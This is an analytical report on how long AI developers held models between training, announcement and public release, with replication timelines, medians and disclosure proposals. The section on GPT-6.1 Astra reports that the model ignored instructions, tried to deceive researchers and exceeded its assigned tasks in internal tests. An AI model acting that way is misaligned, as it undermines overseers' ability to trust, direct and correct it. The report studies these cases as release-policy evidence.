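Rethink Priorities counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to Gopher, a better model, and 23 months to Meta's OPT-175B, which was as good as GPT-3 and whose weights researchers could get.

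The seven months end when DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, between 195 and 217 days after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for almost a year, so outsiders could not see that OpenAI had lost its lead. The first developer to announce a comparable model was Naver, a South Korean internet company, with HyperCLOVA in May 2021. Judging by announcements, an outsider would have thought OpenAI was the only developer with such a model for a year. Counting from the end of GPT-3's training, it was the only one for between 195 and 610 days, or about 14 months if training ended in October 2019. These figures assume that no other laboratory secretly had a similar model.

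Meta published OPT-175B in early May 2022, about four months after it finished training the model. It had therefore matched GPT-3 privately roughly 19 months after GPT-3 appeared. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, and Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people (range 200 to 3,000) could qualify.

It is doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. The study defines a replication as a model of identical design, trained from scratch, that scores within 2 percent of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B was about 2 percent worse on average across 14 tests, so it barely qualified. In January 2023, Cottier added a correction saying that it was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. If so, the estimate of 23 months is too short. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3, but access to its weights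 also required approval. As of 15 November 2022, almost 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, Rethink Priorities was 90 percent confident that nobody could freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

Cost explains much of the difference from GPT-2. The study estimates that computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million (range $5 million to $33 million), about 240 times the Brown students' figure. Trial runs and earlier experiments raised the total to an estimated $49 million. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, better chips had helped reduce the cost of the final run to about $1.7 million, and computing for the whole project cost around $6 million.

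EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but did not succeed. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, used about a sixth as much computing as GPT-3 and performed significantly worse. The group depended on free machines from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware, but could not get enough of them. Sid Black, a main contributor, thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skills to succeed with more computing. Cottier considered that estimate overconfident because the team never got to try.

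### AlphaFold 2 and the Go programs

David Baker's group at the University of Washington described RoseTTAFold, its own program for predicting protein shapes, in a preprint in mid-June 2021, about 197 days after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Baker's group worked from the outline DeepMind had given at the CASP conference and from its own long experience. Science published the RoseTTAFold paper on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper and code came out.

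Nature received DeepMind's paper on 11 May, before the preprint appeared, so the preprint could not have influenced DeepMind's decision to write and submit the paper. It could still have influenced how openly or how fast DeepMind released the code in July.

Replicating AlphaGo Zero took a similar time, though the programmers started with a full description of the method. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released the code of Leela Zero on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's paper, but the program still had to learn to play. Pascutto estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked volunteers to run games on their own computers and pool the results.

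Facebook, which had the computing power to train faster, released ELF OpenGo with its trained weights on 2 May 2018, 196 days after the AlphaGo Zero paper. It reported a 14–0 record against four leading South Korean professionals. ELF OpenGo also beat the then-current version of Leela Zero in nearly every game. Leela Zero's volunteers then added ELF OpenGo's games to their training data.

Nobody could play either program against AlphaGo Zero, so it's impossible to say when one of them equalled it. Beating top professionals is a lower standard, which AlphaGo had met by March 2016. By that standard, DeepMind was more than two years ahead of the first freely available program.

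| System | Nearest public counterpart | Days after announcement | Days after end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | ELF OpenGo, 2 May 2018 | 196 | at least 390 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Brown copy, 22 August 2019 | 189 | 189 to 599 |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, early May 2022 | about 705 | about 705 to 1,098 |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold, mid-June 2021 | about 197 | about 319 to 410 |

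The AlphaGo Zero minimum assumes that DeepMind's first manuscript already covered the three-day version. Three of the four replications came between six and seven months after the announcement. GPT-3 is the exception, mainly because so few organisations could pay for the training. With so few cases, the similar timing could easily be chance, especially as the replications differ in how closely they matched the original systems.

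### Does announcing a system speed up replication?

Rivals learn from announcements that an approach works, and that knowledge may be most of what the largest laboratories lack. Rethink Priorities concludes that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but had not yet seen how useful one would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Cottier estimates that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward their work on larger language models by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

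His starting point for that estimate was how surprising GPT-3 had been. He compared its actual date with three guesses about when experts would have expected it:

| Basis of the guess | Months after GPT-3's actual date | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computing | 25 | 30% |
| Upper range of that trend | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's remark | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is about 11 months, but the guesses range from 2 to 25 months and the weights are personal judgments. Cottier then lowered the figure to six months, partly because a former Google engineer told him that GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising.

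DeepMind's Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" towards a model of Gopher's size. He also said that colleagues had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, so GPT-3 sped up an existing effort.

Access to GPT-3 may have drawn more attention than its announcement. OpenAI wrote the GPT-3 paper to avoid hype and published it without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their later peak until 11 July 2020, then reached the peak between 19 and 25 July, after early API users had posted demonstrations on Twitter. Cottier ranks publicity as the most important factor in speeding up the development of similar models, but is very uncertain whether it changed the plans of any particular leading laboratory. It is therefore difficult for a developer to warn the public without exciting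 competitors, because the demonstrations that make a warning convincing also advertise the technology.

Compared with the cost of computing, the code and data that OpenAI withheld made a modest difference. Rethink Priorities gives these estimates for the two groups that tried to copy GPT-3:

| What was missing | Delay to GPT-NeoX-20B | Delay to OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Open training code | 2 months (range 1 to 6) | 2 weeks (range 1 to 6) |
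| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | 4 weeks (range 1 to 10) | no estimate |

Meta lost less time because it had more engineers. EleutherAI saved time by reusing the hyperparameters OpenAI had published for GPT-3, the settings that control training, such as how far the weights move at each step. The study's summary gives the time saved as one month, but a more detailed section gives it as two weeks, so these figures are rough. For a typical GPT-3-like model, the study estimates that knowing the settings saves 8 percent of the computing needed for a replication, with a range of 1 to 20 percent.

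Other groups gradually published substitutes for what OpenAI kept private, a process that Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, software for training very large language models. Meta used it to train OPT-175B, along with part of the Pile, a text collection that EleutherAI had put together for its own models. One of the Brown students told Shevlane that with NVIDIA's code and enough money, a high-school student could replicate GPT-2.

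Delaying an announcement can slow rivals, though probably by no more than the length of the delay. If a laboratory needs six months to respond to a paper, publishing four months later delays its response by four months at most, and by less if it was already doing similar work. Cottier thinks the delays to the GPT-3 and Gopher papers significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he did not estimate by how much. The case is stronger for GPT-3, because other laboratories learned from it what a very large model could do. They had known this for six months by the time DeepMind finished Gopher.

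## The intervals together, and later releases beside them

The table uses one version of each system, because different versions have different dates. GPT-2 is the 1.5-billion-parameter model, AlphaGo is the version that beat Fan Hui, and AlphaFold is the version in the 2020 assessment. The intervals are in days.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | DALL-E 2 | AlphaGo | AlphaFold 2 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
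| End of training (T) | 31 Dec 2017 to 14 Feb 2019 | 1 May 2019 to 28 May 2020 | 1 Dec 2021 to 6 Apr 2022 | by 5 Oct 2015 | 1 May to 31 July 2020 | 9 to 31 Dec 2020 |
| Record behind T | data cutoff, paper | data cutoff, paper | borrowed method, announcement | match | retraining during a blind assessment | length of the training run |
| Announcement (A) | 14 Feb 2019 | 28 May 2020 | 6 Apr 2022 | 27 Jan 2016 | 30 Nov 2020 | 8 Dec 2021 |
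| First outside access (E) | 5 Nov 2019 | by 11 June 2020 | Apr 2022 | never | 15 July 2021 | never |
| Open access (G) | 5 Nov 2019 | 18 Nov 2021 | 28 Sept 2022 | never | 15 July 2021 | never |
| Weights release (W) | 5 Nov 2019 | never | never | never | 15 July 2021 | never |
| A − T | 0 to 410 | 0 to 393 | 0 to 126 | 114 or more | 122 to 213 | 342 to 364 |
| E − A | 264 | 14 at most | 0 to 24 | none | 227 | none |
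| G − A | 264 | 539 | 175 | none | 227 | none |
| E − T | 264 to 674 | 14 to 407 | 0 to 150 | none | 349 to 440 | none |
| G − T | 264 to 674 | 539 to 932 | 175 to 301 | none | 349 to 440 | none |

The calculations below use 14 days for GPT-3's first outside access, although a few companies had piloted the API earlier.

### Medians, and what moves them

The median of the six training-to-announcement intervals can only be placed between 57 days, if every system waited its shortest possible time, and 379 days, if every system waited its longest. AlphaGo's wait has no upper bound, but counting it as the longest of the six is enough to calculate the upper figure. The shortest of the six waits was at most 126 days, and the longest was at least 342.

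The waits after announcement are more certain because developers publish both dates. For the four systems that reached outsiders, first access came 0 to 264 days after the announcement, and open access came 175 to 539 days after it.

| Wait after announcement | Median of the four released systems | Median of all six, with the unreleased two ranked longest |
|---|---|---|
| First outside access | 121 to 126 | 246 |
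| The same, but with GPT-3's open access in place of its private beta | 246 | 402 |
| Open access for every system | 246 | 402 |

The median wait is about four months if GPT-3's release is dated to the start of its beta, and about eight if it is dated to the end of its waiting list, with the other three systems' dates unchanged. Someone could therefore make developers of the time look quick or slow by choosing a different date for one model.

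Leaving out AlphaGo and Gopher has an effect of the same size. Ranking their waits as longer than the other four gives a median without inventing a length for waits that never ended. But adding the first DALL-E and AlphaFold 1, which outsiders also never got to use, leaves half of the eight systems without a first access date, so there is no finite median.

### Why a superseded system is not still waiting

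Ranking AlphaGo and Gopher last treats them as systems that haven't been released yet. Medical statisticians handle patients this way when a trial ends before the patients have recovered or died. They record that the wait was at least as long as the trial followed them, and call the observation censored. The usual methods assume that the event could still happen, and that the censored patients would have gone on much like the others.

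Neither assumption fits Gopher. Once DeepMind had Chinchilla, which did better on most tests at a quarter of the size, it had little reason to release Gopher. If Gopher is still counted as waiting, its wait since training passed 2,000 days in the middle of 2026 and keeps growing, but that number doesn't reflect any decision DeepMind was still making.

It is better to treat replacement as what statisticians call a competing event, a second way for a wait to end. A stronger AlphaGo played in public 42 days after the announcement of the version that beat Fan, and Chinchilla replaced Gopher in under four months. By day 264 after announcement, four of the six systems had reached some outsiders and DeepMind had replaced the other two. A year after announcement, three systems had opened to everyone, two had been replaced, and GPT-3 still had a waiting list.

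How much outsiders lose also depends on whether the successor is released. People who wanted an OpenAI model to generate images from their own captions waited 456 to 480 days after the first DALL-E was announced, and then a few of them got access to a better system, DALL-E 2. DeepMind kept both Gopher and its successor in-house.

### How far six systems can serve as a baseline

Even if these four released systems had been drawn at random from all the AI systems of the period, their range of 175 to 539 days would have a 12.5 percent chance of missing the true median wait. Each system would have an even chance of falling above or below the median, so the probability of all four falling on the same side would be 2 × (1/2)⁴.

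These systems are not an ideal sample, because they are famous. Each had a startling result, a dispute over its release, or, usually, both. Short waits are probably underrepresented, because a laboratory that quietly put a model's weights online with the paper gave nobody a reason to write its history. The longest waits may also be missing, since a system that its developer never mentioned leaves no public record. There is no way to tell from these cases which error is larger.

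A different selection of models gives very different intervals. Commey compares GPT-2 with four later releases of downloadable weights. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss came with weights on the day of the announcement, and in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. The median wait for weights among the five is zero days, and GPT-2's 264 days is the outlier. But all five are models whose developers published the weights, and Commey warns that five cases cannot show how common any of these patterns is.

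The missing training dates are a bigger obstacle to generalizing than the small number of systems. The window for T is narrower for Gopher and AlphaFold 2 than for any of OpenAI's three models. Only DeepMind's systems certainly waited months between training and announcement, and DeepMind was not selling any of them. A rule for how long companies hold back commercial models would have to rest on OpenAI's three models, where T is least certain. For GPT-3, at least, an insider has said that OpenAI held the paper back for months.

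This pattern is probably deliberate. DeepMind revealed little by printing the length of a training run in an appendix, whereas a company with customers would be showing competitors its schedule. If so, the dates are missing most often for commercial systems, the kind people now want a baseline for.

### Which causes of delay carry over

Peer review accounts for much of DeepMind's waits between training and release. It explains almost none of the wait for later language models, because companies now publish system cards themselves, often on launch day, without journal review.

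In 2020, OpenAI had no way to let outsiders use a model without handing it over, so it had to build a service first. Once the API existed, OpenAI could add the next model to it directly. A shortage of computing power can still delay a release, and it may matter more as AI becomes useful for AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about models that can speed up such research. In ten interviews, limited computing power came up as a reason to keep these models internal, since the same chips can serve customers or advance the company's own research.

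Developers still review models for misuse, but they now start earlier. OpenAI studied GPT-2's risks largely after announcing it, but starting with DALL-E 2 it had outsiders test before the announcement. The time for such tests looks short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists three working days for the UK's AI Security Institute to test Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and quotes a European code of practice that considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. An AI model compiled the list and a person only spot-checked it, so the entries are leads rather than firm evidence. They also cover only outside testers, and a company's own review can take longer.

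Commercial secrecy is the explanation that applies best to later releases, though it does not always delay access. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data while selling access to the model. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said the main reason for the secrecy was "simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*). Researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described commercial pressures both to withhold models and to release them. They mentioned keeping a competitive advantage in 12 interviews, and the need for revenue and investment, which pushes towards release, in 10. A startup founder thought secrecy was less likely than people assumed, because holding a model back is expensive and the laboratories have to raise billions every year.

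Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. Asked whether companies would publicly deploy models that meaningfully speed up AI research, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. These are forecasts by people who agreed to talk (182 were invited), so they are weaker evidence than a release record would be.

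### GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states in its system card that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. This looks like a rare case where the time between training and access is known exactly, and people often cite it as one.

However, Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, told Kahn that the company spent about six months after pre-training fine-tuning GPT-4 for safety and ease of use, which changed its weights. Pre-training therefore ended in August, and the 195 to 225 days measure the age of the base model at release, much as the gap between GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT does.

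Lowe also said that some of the feedback used to refine GPT-4 came from the experience of ChatGPT's users, which gives a tighter bound. ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022, so if OpenAI trained on that feedback, the released weights were at most 104 days old when GPT-4 launched, and possibly much newer. GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 could each have waited longer than that between training and announcement, so GPT-4's wait does not stand out as a long one.

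Anyone in a supported country who paid for ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4 as soon as it was announced. Some people had already used it without knowing, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had started admitting users in February, ran on a version of the model. Microsoft revealed this on launch day. Programmers had also used Codex through Copilot before the Codex paper came out.

### Mythos Preview and the comparison with GPT-2

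On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for defensive security work. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and reports that more than 40 other organisations were getting access.

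According to the card, an early version became available for internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour that Anthropic had never required before. Anthropic calls this the first early version and says that most of the evaluations used the final snapshot, so training apparently continued after 24 February and T came later. The final weights would then have been at most 42 days old at the announcement. Fortune (2026) had already reported the model's existence in March, after a data leak, so the public knew of it slightly before Anthropic announced it.

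Journalists quickly compared Anthropic's Mythos to GPT-2. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous to release since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos the first model other than GPT-2 to be withheld from the public entirely at first. That claim is wrong about GPT-2, because anyone could download the smallest version on the day it was announced. It is also wrong about Mythos being the first since then, because the public got no version of Gopher, Chinchilla or the first DALL-E. Scientific American's claim is easier to defend because it concerns the stated reason for withholding a model, but DeepMind had also cited possible harm when it kept Gopher private.

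| Days | GPT-2, largest model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Training to announcement | 0 to 410 | 0 to 42 |
| Announcement to use by chosen partners | about 80 at most | 0 |
| Announcement to open access | 264 | never |
| Announcement to open access for a successor | not needed | 63 |

The last row needs a caveat because the model Anthropic opened to everyone on 9 June was Claude Fable 5, not Mythos Preview itself. Fortune described Fable 5 as the first general release of a Mythos-class model. Anthropic describes it as one of two configurations of a new model, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos Preview, like the first DALL-E, was therefore succeeded by a newer model without being released to the public, although some outsiders had used it. Open access to Fable 5 was also interrupted. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*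 (2026) notes that Anthropic had to restore it on 1 July.

The two companies' partners also did different work. OpenAI's partners studied GPT-2 under contract, while Anthropic's used Mythos Preview to fix their own software, which is closer to ordinary use. Counting Anthropic's partners as the first outside users seems right, but it makes the company look quick to release the model when nearly everyone else still had no access.

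The comparison between GPT-2 and Mythos Preview is weakest on the evidence of danger. OpenAI feared that people might misuse GPT-2 but later found little evidence that they had. Anthropic had test results for Mythos Preview. The Decoder reports that in several hundred attempts to exploit known holes in the Firefox browser, the previous model succeeded twice and Mythos Preview 181 times. These are the company's own tests, and the developer Simon Willison remarked that withholding a model is also good publicity, though he expected the caution to be warranted in this case. The Decoder also cites Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 achieved little but might set a useful precedent.

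Restricted release has become more common since April. GovAI found that no public model was delayed or withheld in the EU or UK during the first five months of 2026, but that several models were released only to selected organisations. For these models, E and G differ again, as they did for GPT-3.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, nearly two months after deciding to hold back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article quotes OpenAI's explanation that the earlier model had not been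 good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

By the definitions used for the older systems, GPT-6.1 Astra was never released. None of its intervals can be measured, because OpenAI has not published when its training ended and the first public news of it was that it would not be released. GPT-6.2 may be the same model after further training, in which case its weights were finished later and have their own T.

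The cause is also new. OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra did things no one had asked it to do. No system from before ChatGPT waited for that reason, so the older intervals can't be used to estimate how long such a repair takes. One case suggests that it takes weeks, assuming GPT-6.2 is the repaired model.

### What happens when a chronology uses announcement dates

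Studies that need a release date for many models usually pick one rule and apply it throughout. A list that gives GPT-2 as February 2019 and GPT-3 as May 2020 uses announcements. In February 2019 outsiders could run only the smallest GPT-2, and on 28 May 2020 OpenAI had published a paper on GPT-3 and no way to use it. The time between the two models depends heavily on this choice:

| Date used for the largest GPT-2 and for GPT-3 | Days between them |
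|---|---|
| Announcement | 469 |
| First outside access | 219 |
| Open access | 744 |

All three answers are correct, but someone drawing a trend line through release dates could calculate a pace of progress more than three times as fast with one as with another. Of the three, announcements best show when researchers learned that something was possible, but they are a poor guide to when people could misuse it.

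A release date given only by quarter can hide which event was counted as the release. The release table in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) puts GPT-3 in the second quarter of 2020, when the paper appeared and the beta began. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of code written by language models, states its rule: it dates 338 rows of releases by the first public API, product or weights. That rule would leave out Gopher and AlphaGo if it were applied to older systems.

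### What developers might disclose about internal models

Most of the uncertainty in the first table would disappear if developers published one more date for each model. Current proposals rarely include it. Commey wants release records to track four milestones: the announcement, hosted access, the release of the weights, and the day a given group can actually use the model. The fourth is useful because some groups lack the hardware to run a model. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital owns. But his list starts at the announcement, so it would miss any time the model was kept private before then.

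Charnock and colleagues go furthest into detail. Earlier papers had called for regular reports on internal models without settling what should be in them, so they drew up example questions in four groups:

- Capabilities: how an internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to it.
- Usage: what work it does, how long it runs without a person steering it, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
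- Safety measures: what monitoring exists, and whether the developer has tried to defeat it.
- Governance: which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

The end of training is not among the examples, but one proposal would still help to date models. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. If a model is absent from one report and present in the next, it entered internal use between the two, a window of at most 90 days. That would be narrower than the window for T of any OpenAI model in the first table. However, internal use can begin before training ends, as it did with Mythos Preview.

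Companies have reason to object, because rivals could infer from a score or a shift in computing power that a new model is coming, and may hurry as a result. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers could publish summaries, release some details after a short delay, and give the rest to auditors or regulators in confidence. This would protect secrets, but it would leave the public in much the same position as the forecasters who knew nothing of Gopher. Regulators could not tell the people who would need to prepare for a model unless the rules allowed it.

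Laws have started to cover internal use. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both explicitly cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of its risks, but leave terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. A proposed US federal law could be enforced only after a developer had given a system to outsiders. Kwon and Casper add that regulators have no independent way to discover which internal systems exist. Regulators therefore could not distinguish a developer that did not report a model from one that had no model to report.

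### Are equal months equal gaps in ability?

Suppose a company's best model improves by r points a month on some scale, and the public gets each model d months late. The public is then about r × d points behind, so the same delay leaves a larger gap when progress is faster. If r doubles, the company would have to halve its delays to keep the gap from growing.

Leads have become shorter. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of language models' abilities for about a year after release, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4's seven-month wait before its 2023 launch did it no visible harm, but a model held back as long in 2026 could easily come out behind its competitors. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which covers eight developers and 24 benchmarks, finds that a developer typically raises its own best score on a benchmark every 2.5 to 3.3 months.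 A six-month delay therefore spans about two improvements, though any new best score counts as one, however small the gain.

Converting months into ability is harder. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points, up from an earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was similar in size to the 8-point gap, but it took OpenAI eight months, from August 2025 to April 2026. Ability improves in jumps and at different developers, so a wait of 264 days can't be converted into points at a fixed rate.

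*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* proposes counting generations as well as days, because two models that are each 200 days old can be very different numbers of releases behind. Generations may be the better unit for security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares giving a new model to everyone at once with giving it to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind. In its analysis, the value of a head start depends on how much more capable the new generation is than the previous one, rather than on how capable it is overall.

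Substitutes also arrive sooner now. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 evaluations, the gap was six to ten months. In mid-November 2022, almost 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, there was probably no freely downloadable model that was clearly better than GPT-3. If a developer today kept a waiting list for as long as OpenAI did for GPT-3, it would, on these figures, still be screening applicants about a year after people could download a comparable model.

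The clearest contrast is between the last step of GPT-2's release and the announcement of Mythos Preview. OpenAI published its largest GPT-2 model 77 days after the second largest, and readers did not find the larger model's stories significantly more credible. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after launching Claude Opus 4.6, and the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 2 with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.
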